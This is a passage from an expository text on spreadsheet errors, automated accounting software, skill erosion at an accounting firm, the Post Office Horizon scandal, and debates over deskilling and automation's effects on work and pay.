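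A user can also destroy a formula by typing a number over it. Someone who replaces =B4/C4 with 200 gets the right answer today, but if the firm later shortens the machine's life to 48 months, the charge stays at €200 instead of rising to €250. Raymond Panko's *Spreadsheet Errors* (2000) cites a survey that found this error in about 30% of an Australian mining company's spreadsheets. Locking the formula cells prevents this error, but surveys suggested that at most half of spreadsheets had this protection.

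### How many spreadsheets contain errors

Panko, who taught at the University of Hawaii, collected results from laboratory experiments on spreadsheet errors. Participants built a spreadsheet from a written problem with a known answer, so the researchers could identify every error. By 2000 about a thousand people had taken part, and 51% of their spreadsheets were wrong, though most had only 25 to 50 cells. Panko's later review, *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016), covered fourteen experiments with 967 people working alone and found errors in an average of 3.9% of cells.

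Some of these errors were slips, such as pointing to the wrong cell, while others were logic errors or omissions. In one experiment, 45% were logic errors, 31% omissions and 23% slips. The bookkeeper's short range is a slip. Leaving a machine off the sheet entirely would be an omission, and none of the formulas would look wrong.

Most participants were students, but experience may not help much. One experiment found no significant difference in the share of spreadsheets with errors between undergraduates, inexperienced business students, and business students with at least 250 hours of experience developing spreadsheets. However, the experienced group had only seventeen people, and 24% of their spreadsheets were wrong, compared with 35% in the other two groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

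The other evidence comes from audits of spreadsheets that organisations used. Panko's earlier review reports errors in 24% of 367 spreadsheets, but in 91% of the 54 audited in 1997 or later. He attributes the higher rate to better auditing methods. The definition of an error also matters, because 273 of the older spreadsheets came from a British tax audit that counted only errors large enough to require more tax. His 2016 review reports errors in 94% of 85 spreadsheets, most of them from commercial auditors.

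Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, argued that such averages are unreliable, criticising an earlier version of the 94% figure and an accompanying estimate that 5.2% of cells were wrong. Several of the audits were unpublished, and most included little explanation of what counted as an error. The largest source for the cell rate was a set of thirty financial models in which auditors had raised "issues" about 6.9% of the formulas. These issues were questions for the developer that might not turn out to be errors, and the auditors raised them on first versions, which developers then revised six times on average. Panko's 2016 average still includes those thirty models.

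The same researchers also audited 25 working spreadsheets from five organisations and discussed every suspicious cell with the person who had built the sheet (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2008, *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*). Only 117 of the 381 issues proved to be errors, and nine of the spreadsheets had none. Forty-seven of the errors had no effect on the results, often because a formula pointed to the wrong cell but that cell held the same number as the right one. Most of the others changed a result by less than 10%, but four changed a result by more than 100%, and the largest error came to over $110 million.

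This is better evidence than a count of suspicious cells, but it may understate errors because the researchers asked volunteers for spreadsheets they understood well. Even so, 16 of the 25 contained an error. Errors seem to be common in large working spreadsheets, and serious ones much less common.

### From a wrong cell to a wrong total

Even a low error rate per cell can make a wrong total likely, because a total depends on many cells and a single error may be enough to make it wrong. If each formula has a 1% chance of being wrong, the probability that a hundred formulas are all right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance of at least one error is therefore about 63%.

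The table repeats this calculation for three error rates. The two lower rates come from an earlier audit by Powell's group of fifty working spreadsheets, and they differ because the group defined an error in two ways. The highest rate is Panko's laboratory average.

| Formulas with an error | Chance of an error among 25 formulas | Chance of an error among 100 formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 18% | 55% |
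| 1.8% | 36% | 84% |
| 3.9% | 63% | 98% |

The calculation assumes that errors occur independently and that each one changes the total, but neither assumption is quite true. A user who copies a formula down a thousand rows has far fewer than a thousand separate chances to make a mistake. Some errors are also harmless. If 40% of them have no effect, as in the audit of 25 spreadsheets, the chance of a wrong total from a hundred formulas with a 1% error rate falls from 63% to about 45%. However, a harmless error can become harmful later. A formula that points to the wrong cell may give the right answer while that cell and the correct one hold the same value, but it will give a wrong answer as soon as they differ.

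Panko compares these rates with those in ordinary programming, where inspections find errors in roughly 2% to 4% of lines. Spreadsheet users are no more careless than programmers, but they seldom test their work as thoroughly. Software firms spend a large share of their effort on testing, about 30% in one set of 84 projects, and remove most of the errors before anyone uses the program.

### Errors that got through

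In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published *Growth in a Time of Debt*, which politicians cited to support spending cuts. It reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of national income had shrunk by an average of 0.1% a year since the Second World War. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts, couldn't reproduce the figure, and the two economists sent him their spreadsheet. In 2013 Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin reported that one formula averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of 30 to 49, and so left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.

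This is the same mistake as the bookkeeper's, but it accounted for only about 0.3 percentage points of the difference between the published figure and the corrected one of 2.2% annual growth. Most of the rest came from years of data that Reinhart and Rogoff had left out, and from giving each country equal weight however long it had spent above 90%. They accepted that the formula was wrong but defended the weighting. Reading the formulas could settle whether there was an error, but not how to weight the countries, which was a disagreement about method.

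In January 2012 JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office adopted a new model for value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio might lose on a bad day. The bank's own task force later found that the model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets, and that staff copied data between them by hand. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. For a rate that rises from 2 to 3, it gave 1 ÷ 5, or 20%, instead of 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40%. The task force concluded that this error had probably halved the model's measure of volatility and so lowered the reported risk. The office lost about $6 billion that year on trades that its staff had chosen and the formula had made look less risky.

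Public Health England left 15,841 positive COVID-19 tests out of its daily figures for 25 September to 2 October 2020. According to the BBC, the agency was loading laboratory results into an old Excel file format that holds at most 65,536 rows. Each case took up several rows, so one file had room for only about 1,400 cases, and the rest were lost. The people who tested positive had received their results, but contact tracers did not get their details until the agency found the problem. This could have happened even if every formula was correct, because the limit was in the file format, a lower layer that most users never think about. The limit became a leak only when the number of cases grew.

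### Being able to read a formula and checking it

Once Herndon had the spreadsheet file, he found that the formula's range was too short. Reinhart and Rogoff could have read the same formula at any time for years, but evidently hadn't noticed the error.

In *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection* (1996), Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues tested whether seeing the formulas helps people find errors. They planted eight errors in a one-page spreadsheet and asked 113 business students to look for them. Some students could see the formulas and others saw only the numbers. The students found about half of the errors, and those with the formulas did no better than those without. Students who worked from a printout found more errors than those who worked on screen, but took longer. Better tools may help. In an experiment by Chan, people detected significantly more errors when arrows on the screen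 showed which cells depended on which.

Panko's later review found an average error detection rate of 60% across nine experiments with more than a thousand people. The rate depends heavily on the type of error. When experienced developers searched a spreadsheet with fourteen errors, fewer than 10% caught the three hardest, and nobody found all fourteen.

Working in a group helps people find errors, but less than one might hope. In one of Panko's experiments, individuals found 63% of the errors and teams of three found 83%. If each person's misses had been independent of the others', the teams would have missed only about 5% (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37). Instead they missed 17%, presumably because errors that are hard for one person to see are hard for everyone.

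Using a spreadsheet also does little to expose its errors. The critical review by Powell and colleagues describes an experiment in which seventy people built a sheet and then changed some of its assumptions to answer "what if" questions. Only thirteen corrected any of their errors along the way, and the group introduced more new errors than it removed.

Checking someone else's work is harder still. In *Spreadsheet Comprehension*, Srinivasa Ragavan, Sarkar and Gordon (2021) watched fifteen people read unfamiliar spreadsheets as part of their real jobs. The participants spent about 40% of their time looking for information they needed to understand the sheet. Often they failed to find it and guessed, and twelve of the fifteen decided to go back to the author. This fits Peter Naur's argument that the people who wrote a program are the ones who understand it. A reader can see that the machine's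 life is 60 months, but not why the owner chose that figure.

Thorough inspection also takes a lot of time. Panko recommends software firms' method of having several people read the same code separately, at no more than about 100 lines an hour. The spreadsheets that became evidence after the collapse of the energy company Enron averaged over 2,200 formulas each. At that speed, a team of three would need 66 hours of combined work to inspect one. Many of the formulas are copies, which would reduce the time, but nobody has established the right speed for spreadsheets. Panko's review reports that developers who were asked whether they spent 20% to 40% of their time on testing typically answered that doing so would be crazy.

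People are also less inclined to look for errors they don't believe are there. In a 1999 experiment, students who had just built a spreadsheet gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance that they had made an error, but 86% had made one. When the researchers later told the class this and asked who thought they were among the 14% without errors, well over half raised their hands.

In their audit of 25 working spreadsheets, Powell and colleagues found no errors in the five from one small consulting firm. These spreadsheets were simple in design and well documented. Most builders elsewhere had done no testing, and they most often gave lack of time as the reason for poor work. But when the researchers pointed to a faulty formula, its builder could usually see immediately what was wrong.

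## Accounting software that makes the entries

People who use accounting software fill in forms, and the software makes the ledger entries from rules that somebody else set up. Unlike people who build their own spreadsheets, they didn't write the formulas and often can't see them.

A small firm might buy a package that handles its invoices, bank account and tax returns. A large one is more likely to use an enterprise system, which keeps purchasing, stock, payroll and accounts in one database. Both use rules that link each kind of event to the accounts it affects. When a clerk records a supplier's invoice and picks the category "Machinery", the software debits the machinery account and credits the supplier's account. When the firm pays, the software debits the supplier's account and credits the bank. The clerk never decides whether an amount is a debit or a credit, so the mistakes that a trial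 balance used to catch, such as a credit written in the debit column, are rare.

The software also checks entries before it posts them. It can reject a date in a month the firm has already closed, or an invoice number the same supplier has used before. Many systems compare each invoice with the order and the delivery record. If a firm orders ten drills at €80 and the supplier bills it for twelve, the system holds the €960 invoice until someone explains the difference. Large payments wait for a second person's approval, and the firm can set permissions so that no employee can both add a new supplier and pay it.

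The software also keeps an audit trail, a log of who entered or changed each item and when. In a well-controlled system, users can't erase a posted entry. To correct a mistake, they post an entry that reverses it and then a correct one, so the mistake stays on record, as it did when bookkeepers crossed out errors in a handwritten ledger.

These controls check whether an entry has the right form and comes from someone entitled to make it, but they are much worse at detecting whether it is true. An invoice for a machine that never arrived will pass if someone falsely records the delivery. When a manager approves a payment, the manager and the clerk may each be relying on the other to catch mistakes.

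### The machine in the asset register

To record the €12,000 machine, the bookkeeper now opens a form in the asset register and enters the cost, the date (1 April) and an asset class, "Machinery". The class supplies the other settings: a life of sixty months, equal instalments, no resale value, the accounts to use, and the 25% tax rule. Every month, the software posts €200 to "Depreciation expense" and "Accumulated depreciation". It also keeps the tax schedule and reports the difference between the book and tax values.

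Tracking the gap by hand is tedious because it lasts longer than the machine's life in the books.

| End of year | Value in the books | Value for tax | Gap between the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | €5,400.00 | €5,062.50 | €337.50 |
| 4 | €3,000.00 | €3,796.88 | −€796.88 |
| 5 | €600.00 | €2,847.66 | −€2,247.66 |
| 6 | €0.00 | €2,135.74 | −€2,135.74 |

The last monthly charge falls in March of year six, but the firm still has €2,135.74 to deduct for tax at the end of that year. A firm with three hundred machines of different ages has a gap like this for each one.

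The software also prevents the errors from the earlier examples. A competent vendor will have dealt with the fractions that cost the FORTRAN programmer €40, and the monthly run includes every machine in the register, so no total can leave out the last row. The run still misses a machine that nobody registers, for instance if the clerk codes its invoice as "Repairs".

The bookkeeper can now make a new kind of mistake by picking the wrong class. Suppose they choose "Computers", which has a life of 36 months and the same tax rule. The software charges €333.33 a month, or €3,000 by December instead of €1,800. The machine's book value is then €9,000, the same as its tax value, so the report shows a gap of zero. A reviewer could easily take this to mean that everything is in order. Anyone who divides 12,000 by 60 will find the error in a minute, but the bookkeeper no longer has to do that sum to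 make the entry.

The owner may still decide how long a particular machine will last, but the figure often comes from the machine's asset class, which an administrator or outside consultant set up, perhaps years earlier, for every machine the firm buys. The legislature still sets the depreciation rate for tax, but the vendor turns the law into a rule in the software. If the rate falls to 20% in year three, an update reduces that year's deduction from €1,687.50 to €1,350, and the bookkeeper may learn of it from a notice on the screen. The bookkeeper can often override these settings if the firm's permissions allow it, but needs to know enough to see when they are wrong.

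### Seven years without doing the task

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) studies what happened to that knowledge at a Finnish accounting firm where software had done the same job for years. The firm, given the pseudonym AccComp, had nearly 1,000 employees and annual revenue of around €130 million. One of its units kept the accounts of client companies, including energy companies with large and complicated equipment. The researchers began in 2016 by asking how automation affected accountants' work in general. Three experienced accountants told them, unprompted, that they were struggling with a task they had been responsible for all along. The study grew to 25 interviews with 16 people, of whom thirteen worked at the firm, two at the software vendor and one at the national association of accounting firms.

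The task was fixed-asset accounting, which covers depreciation on machines, vehicles and buildings. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), an earlier paper on the case by the same group, explains that this is notoriously awkward in Finland. A company may charge depreciation in its books but leave it "on the shelf" for tax and deduct it later, and it has to report this on separate forms. The law gives little practical guidance on how to fill them in. If nobody adjusts for the differences between book and tax depreciation, they build up over the years and become hard to trace.

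Until 2008 AccComp's accountants did much of this by hand. The firm then bought a specialised program, which the researchers call FAMSyst. Accountants entered each item's price and depreciation method, and FAMSyst calculated the figures for the books and for tax. It filled in a form identical to the tax office's and supplied answers to questions the office was likely to ask. Updates kept it current with the law. Accountants could press F1 to see an explanation of how it had handled an item.

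FAMSyst seems to have worked almost perfectly. Errors that had led to frequent correspondence with the tax office largely disappeared, and the accountants had time for other work. They seldom used the explanations. One accountant, who was legally responsible for her clients' records, admitted that she often stopped listening in training sessions because the software would apply the new rules whether she understood them or not. When the tax office did have a question, another accountant with the same responsibility copied FAMSyst's suggested answer into her reply without thinking much about it.

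In 2015 senior managers replaced FAMSyst and the main accounting system with a single new system, so that everyone would use the same platform. Neither they nor the accountants realised how much of the fixed-asset work FAMSyst did, and the accountants couldn't say which functions the new system would need. One function that the firm left out as a "luxury feature" turned out to allocate the differences between book and tax depreciation. The accountants had to go back to Excel. The one colleague whose job had been to keep up with the rules was unhappy about the decision and soon left.

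Some months later, the tax office and clients began asking why balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had allocated the differences, because nobody had known that they had to. AccComp hired FAMSyst's vendor to trace the missing amounts and produce correct tax reports. When the head of the unit, who knew fixed-asset accounting well, asked an accountant where certain numbers in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the FAMSyst report.

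### How reliance fed on itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain this with a model of feedback loops. People can make a laborious task easier by practising until they are quick at it, which takes a long time, or by handing it to software, which helps immediately. At AccComp, handing tasks to software displaced practice.

As the accountants relied on FAMSyst and nothing went wrong, they came to assume that nothing would. The researchers call this complacency and trace three changes in the work to it. The accountants paid less attention to what the software was doing, so they stopped knowing which steps the task involved. They put less effort into keeping up with tax law. And they sent reports to the tax office without examining them. This work had kept them in practice, and their skills declined as they did less of it. Doing the task by hand would now have been harder, so they needed the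 software even more.

The managers were part of another loop. Automation saved time and improved the unit's results, so they saw no reason to insist on training. Only one accountant, the colleague who later left, had to attend outside courses. The F1 explanations may have made matters worse, because knowing they could look something up made people feel safe enough not to do it.

"Complacency" is a slightly unfair word for some of this. If it means checking a reliable system less than its error rate warrants, the accountants' neglect of the reports may have been reasonable, since FAMSyst apparently made hardly any errors. If one report in a thousand were wrong and each took half an hour to check, an accountant would spend about 500 hours finding one mistake. The accountants also had independent evidence that the software was reliable, because auditors and the tax office had raised no problems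 for years. But they misjudged their own ability to do without the software, which the dull work of checking would have helped to preserve.

AccComp's accountants regained the skill by studying the law and the old manual, opening past cases in a copy of FAMSyst that still worked offline, and exporting its forms to Excel to work out how the software had calculated its figures. They also wrote their own manuals. The firm ran workshops, sent people to Chamber of Commerce courses and made attendance compulsory this time. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, the accountants' skills were clearly improving, and the firm had begun looking for ways to automate the repetitive parts again.

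The evidence for all this comes from employees' recollections at one firm. Nobody tested the accountants before, during or after the FAMSyst years, and only four people had experienced the loss of skills themselves. Two of those four had joined around the time the software arrived, so they had probably never learned the harder cases rather than forgotten them. The accountants also wanted the old software back, and describing how difficult work was without it helped their case. Still, few professionals would falsely claim that they could no longer do their job, and the missing allocations are documented. I give the missing allocations more weight than the arrows in the model, which fit the case well but came from the same interviews.

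### Older warnings about automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described much of this more than thirty years earlier, in chemical plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate what they can and leave people with the rest, which usually means watching the system and taking over when it fails. People get good at taking over through practice, which automation removes. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions. After a long period of only watching, the same person may overshoot and correct repeatedly, and can't tell whether the plant is misbehaving or the last adjustment was clumsy. Something has usually gone wrong by the time the operator takes over, so the job needs more skill than normal.

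Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when little was happening on it. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. She also worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, whom the next generation would not be able to replace. AccComp's office had both people who had done the work manually and people who had not.

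Bainbridge argues mainly from other people's studies, and an important difference between her examples and accounting is the time available. A plant operator may have seconds to react, but an accountant has time to recalculate the entries for a few machines by hand every month. Bainbridge suggested something similar for operators, who would take manual control for a short period in each shift. She thought the most successful systems might need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to step in. AccComp's managers saw no failures and drew the opposite conclusion.

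Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton's theory of technology dominance, developed in 1998, concerns software that advises professionals such as auditors. In *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (2022), Sutton, Arnold and Holt restate its eight propositions. The first four predict that beginners will rely on the advice most, and that experienced people will rely on it when the task is complex, they know the system, and it works through a problem much as they would. The next two predict that a beginner using a system built for experts risks worse decisions, and that an expert using a suitable system makes better ones. The last two predict that long use erodes individual skill and slows the growth of knowledge in the whole profession.

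The theory's predictions about reliance have held up fairly well. Two experiments reviewed by Sutton and colleagues supported most of them, but couldn't test the effect of familiarity with the system because all the participants rated theirs as high. The predictions also fit the case of AccComp's most experienced fixed-asset accountant, who had fifteen years at the firm and came to trust FAMSyst completely. The predictions about long-term skill are harder to test because researchers would have to follow people for years. The 2022 extension adds possible reasons for the loss of skill. Beginners may concentrate on getting through the screens instead of learning the subject, and experts may become less skilled during a "skill lay-off", in the theory's terms.

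Laboratory experiments have mostly studied a more immediate effect, on how well people take over when automation fails partway through a session. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of eighteen such experiments. They ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation. The degree rises as a system moves from gathering information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, or as it does more of the work within one of these stages. In a hospital, for example, a system might raise an alarm at the first stage, suggest a diagnosis at the second, recommend a drug at the third and run the pump that delivers it at the fourth.

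More automation was associated with better performance while the system worked, but worse performance when people had to take over. The average rank correlations were 0.51 and −0.34, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no consistent relationship. With more automation, people also tended to know less about what was going on. The harm seemed most likely once a system chose the action as well as analysing information. By that standard, a spreadsheet that calculates depreciation is safer than FAMSyst, which went well beyond analysis by also choosing the treatment and filling in the form.

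Individual experiments don't all fit this pattern. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people recovered worse from a failure if the system had been doing the task for them, but they had a better grasp of the situation when the system made the decisions. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that only four of the eighteen experiments used anyone other than students. Only one of those four, an experiment with air traffic controllers, tested what happened when people had to take over, and it found no difference. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own simulator study, licensed nuclear plant operators were more aware of the situation with more automation, and performed no worse.

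There is decent evidence that students lose track of simple automated tasks, but little evidence on whether professionals lose track of complex ones. None of it measures how seven years without practice affects an accountant, and AccComp is still one of the few detailed cases of that.

### Horizon and the subpostmasters

AccComp's accountants could reopen old cases, read the law and pay the vendor to find the fault, but the people who ran Britain's post offices had to pay for discrepancies they had no way to trace.

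From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, a till and accounting system, in its branches. ICL, a British computer company owned by Fujitsu, built it. Subpostmasters, who are self-employed and often run a shop on the same premises, operated most of the branches. Horizon recorded each sale, deposit and withdrawal at the counter and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. At the end of each accounting period, weekly at first and later monthly, the subpostmaster counted them and entered the totals.

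Suppose a branch starts with £20,000 in cash, takes £9,000 in deposits and pays out £14,000. It should have £15,000. If a fault makes Horizon record a £1,000 deposit twice, the recorded balance is £16,000, the subpostmaster counts £15,000, and the account shows a shortfall of £1,000. It would show the same shortfall if an assistant had stolen £1,000. The count is an independent check of the kind Babbage wanted, and it shows that something is wrong, but not whether the error is in the till or in the record.

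In 2015, a subpostmaster at Dalmellington in Scotland transferred £8,000 to a smaller branch. The screen didn't clear when she confirmed the transfer, so she pressed the key again. Horizon recorded the transfer four times, and she appeared to be £24,000 short.

To find such an error, a subpostmaster would have needed to compare the branch's transactions with the records behind them. Fujitsu held Horizon's audit trail, and the branch had only limited reports. Even the Post Office had to request the full data, under a contract that charged for requests above an annual limit. From 2005, a subpostmaster who found a shortfall at the end of the month could not start the next period without either paying it in or accepting it as a debt to be settled later. The screen had no button for disputing the shortfall, so subpostmasters had to ring a helpline, and many recalled being told that nobody else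 was having problems.

The contract made subpostmasters liable for losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error. In practice the Post Office treated a shortfall on Horizon as proof of such a loss. Some used their savings or borrowed from relatives to make up the difference. Others couldn't pay and needed to open the next morning, so they signed off accounts they knew did not match the cash. The Post Office then prosecuted them for false accounting.

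The Post Office also denied for years that anyone could alter a branch's accounts from outside, when Fujitsu staff could insert, change or delete transactions without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In the older version of Horizon, an inserted transaction could look as if someone in the branch had made it, so the audit trail, which is meant to show who made each entry, could identify the wrong person.

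A group of 555 claimants led by Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, took the Post Office to the High Court. In March 2019 Mr Justice Fraser held in a judgment on the contracts that the Post Office owed subpostmasters a duty of good faith. In December, in a separate judgment on the software, he found that the original Horizon was "not remotely robust". He also found that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts, that Fujitsu had remote access, which the Post Office had denied, and that subpostmasters could not investigate the causes of shortfalls by themselves. He compared the Post Office's insistence that the system was reliable to maintaining that the earth is flat.

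Horizon handled enormous numbers of transactions correctly, and the judgment did not find that it was usually wrong. Some shortfalls must have come from ordinary mistakes or theft. Nobody can now say how many, because the Post Office so often demanded the money without finding out the cause.

By then British courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon, most of them in private prosecutions by the Post Office. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in West Byfleet in Surrey, went to prison in 2010 while pregnant, after being wrongly convicted of stealing about £74,000. Her defence had asked for more data about the system, but was not told about a bug that made branch accounts wrong, which staff at Fujitsu and the Post Office had been discussing shortly before her trial. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others, and held that the prosecutions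 had been an abuse of the court's process. Appeals were slow and many people never brought one, so in May 2024 Parliament passed a statute quashing most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, a highly unusual step. Scotland passed its own act soon afterwards.

### The presumption that the computer was right

The prosecutions were easier to win because English courts presume that a machine was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 partly reversed this presumption for computers in criminal cases. A party relying on a computer record had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record.

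In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing the section. It argued that the requirement was hard to satisfy as systems grew more complex, that a certificate from someone in the office proved little, and that a defendant could still challenge the record without it. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and the repeal took effect in 2000, while Horizon was being rolled out to the branches.

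The Commission had a point about the certificates, since a manager who signed one for Horizon would probably have done so in good faith, knowing nothing about its bugs. But a defendant can challenge a record only with some evidence of a fault, and in these cases Fujitsu and the Post Office held that evidence in their error logs and support records. Subpostmasters who said the computer must be wrong could seldom explain how, which could sound like an excuse to a jury.

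A group of lawyers and computer scientists, including Paul Marshall and Bev Littlewood, has proposed instead that the party relying on the system should first disclose its known errors, security arrangements and change records. If these gave reason for doubt, that party would have to prove that the faults had not affected the evidence. Nobody would have to certify that a large program has no bugs, which nobody can honestly do. The presumption was still in force in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on whether to change it.

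## What office computing did to skill, pay and discretion

AccComp's accountants forgot how to handle fixed assets, though nobody there had intended it. Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that managers often take skill out of work deliberately. He called the method the separation of conception from execution, meaning that managers plan a job and workers only carry it out. Prony's adders had worked under an early version of this.

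Braverman's main example was Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who founded "scientific management". A machinist cutting metal on a lathe had to choose the machine's speed, the depth of the cut, the shape of the tool and other variables, twelve in all by Taylor's count. Starting in 1880, Taylor spent twenty-six years on tests, cut up more than 800,000 pounds of iron and steel, and reduced the results to a slide rule that gave the best combination for each step. Machinists then had to follow instructions drawn from the tests instead of their own experience. "All possible brain work should be removed from the shop," Taylor wrote. He expected his system to reach its full potential only when cheaper, less able men ran almost all of the machines. This was an application of Babbage's principle of buying no more skill than a job needs.

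The slide rule was an abstraction layer, like a table of logarithms. But a navigator used the table for his own calculations, while the slide rule replaced decisions the machinist used to make himself. Braverman attributes the harm less to the tool than to who decides how people use it.

Braverman saw the same thing happening in offices. Managers dreaded depending on what individual clerks knew, he wrote, so they tried to record everything in a form that machines could handle. Clerks then lost the information and training they needed to deal with errors and special cases. This fairly describes AccComp's accountants after they lost FAMSyst, though their managers had not intended it.

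Braverman also pointed out that clerical pay in the United States had fallen below the pay for any kind of manual work. This is weak evidence of lost skill. Women held about three-quarters of clerical jobs in 1971, and Braverman himself thought employers could pay less because custom and hiring practice steered women into those jobs.

Taylor answered the charge that he was turning men into automatons by saying that a labourer could now do much of a machinist's work, for better wages, and that the machinist could become a foreman. Braverman replied that this works only while an industry is growing. He argued that new workers, who came from farms and had never known the craft, took the simplified job as normal, and that over several generations people came to mean less by the word "skill". He may have been right about that, but it makes his theory hard to test, because a supporter can dismiss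 any record of rising skill by saying that the standard has dropped.

### Objections to the deskilling thesis

In *The Deskilling Controversy*, the sociologist Paul Attewell (1987) criticised the theory, evidence and methods behind Braverman's deskilling claim. He concentrated on the computerisation of clerical work, where he thought the weaknesses in the methods were easiest to see. Many case studies had described clerical jobs that became narrower and more fragmented after computers arrived. In his own study of the insurance industry, Attewell found some jobs like that, but a larger number had become more demanding.

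The two sides disagreed partly because they measured different things. Braverman's supporters mostly looked at what happened inside a job, while their opponents often counted how many jobs of each kind there were. Suppose an office with ninety clerks and ten accountants buys a computer, simplifies the clerks' work, and ends up with sixty clerks and forty accountants. Both sides could cite this office as evidence, because the average employee now needs more skill even though each remaining clerk needs less. Several studies of the whole economy found little sign that the skill required within occupations had fallen since 1949, though such averages can hide large changes in a single trade.

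Job titles can also distort measures of skill. According to *The Upgrading and Downgrading of Occupations* (1988), case studies of clerical deskilling tended to ignore variety within occupations and shifts in the boundaries between them. If two of an office's ten clerks handle the difficult accounts and their manager starts calling them accountants, the average clerk's job becomes simpler on paper, even though all ten people do the same work as before.

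The result also depends on which earlier job is used for comparison. Someone who types invoice numbers into a terminal has a much less skilled job than a bookkeeper who kept a firm's whole ledger by hand, but has lost very little compared with one of Prony's adders, because managers had divided up plenty of clerical work long before they had computers.

The direction of these effects can also change over time. The 1988 study *New Technology, Job Content, and Worker Alienation* found that jobs in one industry had become more skilled between 1950 and 1980. But it also found that in more recent years, people in more automated workplaces tended to have less autonomy and less demanding work. The second finding comes from comparing workplaces, so it could partly reflect which employers chose to automate.

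This evidence is enough to reject the idea that computers always deskill clerical work, but not Braverman's account of what some managers wanted. Taylor, for example, said openly that he wanted cheaper workers.

### The same system in two kinds of office

Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist at Harvard Business School, gave the best-known explanation of why the results varied so much. For *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), she studied pulp mills, a bank, an insurance company and other workplaces that were bringing in computers. A computer that takes over a task also produces a detailed record of it. Managers can use the computer to do what workers did, which Zuboff called automating. They can also give workers the information in that record and let them act on it, for which she invented the word "informating".

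In the mills, operators used to judge the pulp by how it looked, smelled and felt. After the change they sat in a control room and read numbers on a screen. Their old skill was of little use, and they had to learn to infer from the numbers what was happening in the plant. Those who learned could understand the whole process better than before, but they needed time, training and permission to try things. Zuboff found that managers were often reluctant to provide these, partly because their authority rested on knowing things that workers didn't. The same data also let managers watch people more closely.

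The insurance clerks fared worse. Zuboff asked office workers to draw their jobs before and after the computer system arrived, and many of the "after" pictures showed people stuck at their desks and cut off from their colleagues.

The asset register from the bookkeeping example could narrow or widen the bookkeeper's discretion. One firm might limit the bookkeeper to entering the machine's cost, date and class. Another might let the bookkeeper look up every machine the firm has scrapped in ten years, notice that most lasted seven years instead of five, and propose a longer life for the whole class. Both firms use the same software and differ only in the permissions they set and what the manager expects.

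Four case studies of insurers in *Computer Rationalization and the Transformation of Work* support Zuboff on this point. Some insurers used computers to tighten Taylor's kind of control, and others used them to combine tasks and pass decisions down to staff, with mixtures in between. Case studies like these and Zuboff's show that managers have a choice, but they can't show how often managers choose each approach or what happened to pay.

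### Easy tasks and expert tasks

Computers have taken over many routine tasks, meaning those that follow explicit rules, and jobs with many such tasks have become scarcer. Economists were puzzled that pay in these jobs had often gone up. Using data on nearly the whole American workforce, David Autor and Neil Thompson argue in *Expertise* (2025) that the effect on pay depends on whether the computer takes over the easy part of a job or the hard part.

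Their argument rests on two assumptions. One is that people with more expertise can do everything that people with less can, but not the reverse. The other is that tasks come in bundles, so anyone in an occupation has to be able to do every task in it that machines haven't taken over. Professionals who travel for work, for example, mostly keep their own receipts, because only the traveller knows what each expense was for.

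In the formal model, workers' expertise levels are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each worker can do any task rated at or below their own level. An occupation whose hardest task is rated 0.7 is therefore open to 30% of workers, and one whose hardest task is rated 0.4 is open to 60%. Every occupation also includes some generic tasks that anybody can do, such as greeting customers. The model assumes that machines take over the lower-rated tasks first. Suppose they can already do tasks rated up to 0.3, and now become able to do tasks rated up to 0.5.

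- People in the 0.7 occupation hand more of their easier tasks to machines and spend the time on harder ones. They produce more, their pay rises, and still only 30% of workers can do the job.
- In the 0.4 occupation, machines now do everything that required expertise. The 40% of workers who couldn't enter before can do so now, and pay falls to the level of other jobs that anyone can do.

Total output rises in this model, but someone always ends up worse off. The hardest task in the 0.7 occupation hasn't changed, so everyone who could enter it before still can, and it shrinks only relative to occupations that have opened up. In a real office, fewer people may be able to enter the occupation, because there is less simple work to give beginners.

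### Measuring expertise by rare words

To test this, Autor and Thompson used the words in official job descriptions to estimate how much expertise thousands of tasks require. Experts tend to use words that are rare in general but common in one field, such as "elasticity" in economics. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it appears in law, medicine, journalism and fiction, so it is weak evidence of expertise.

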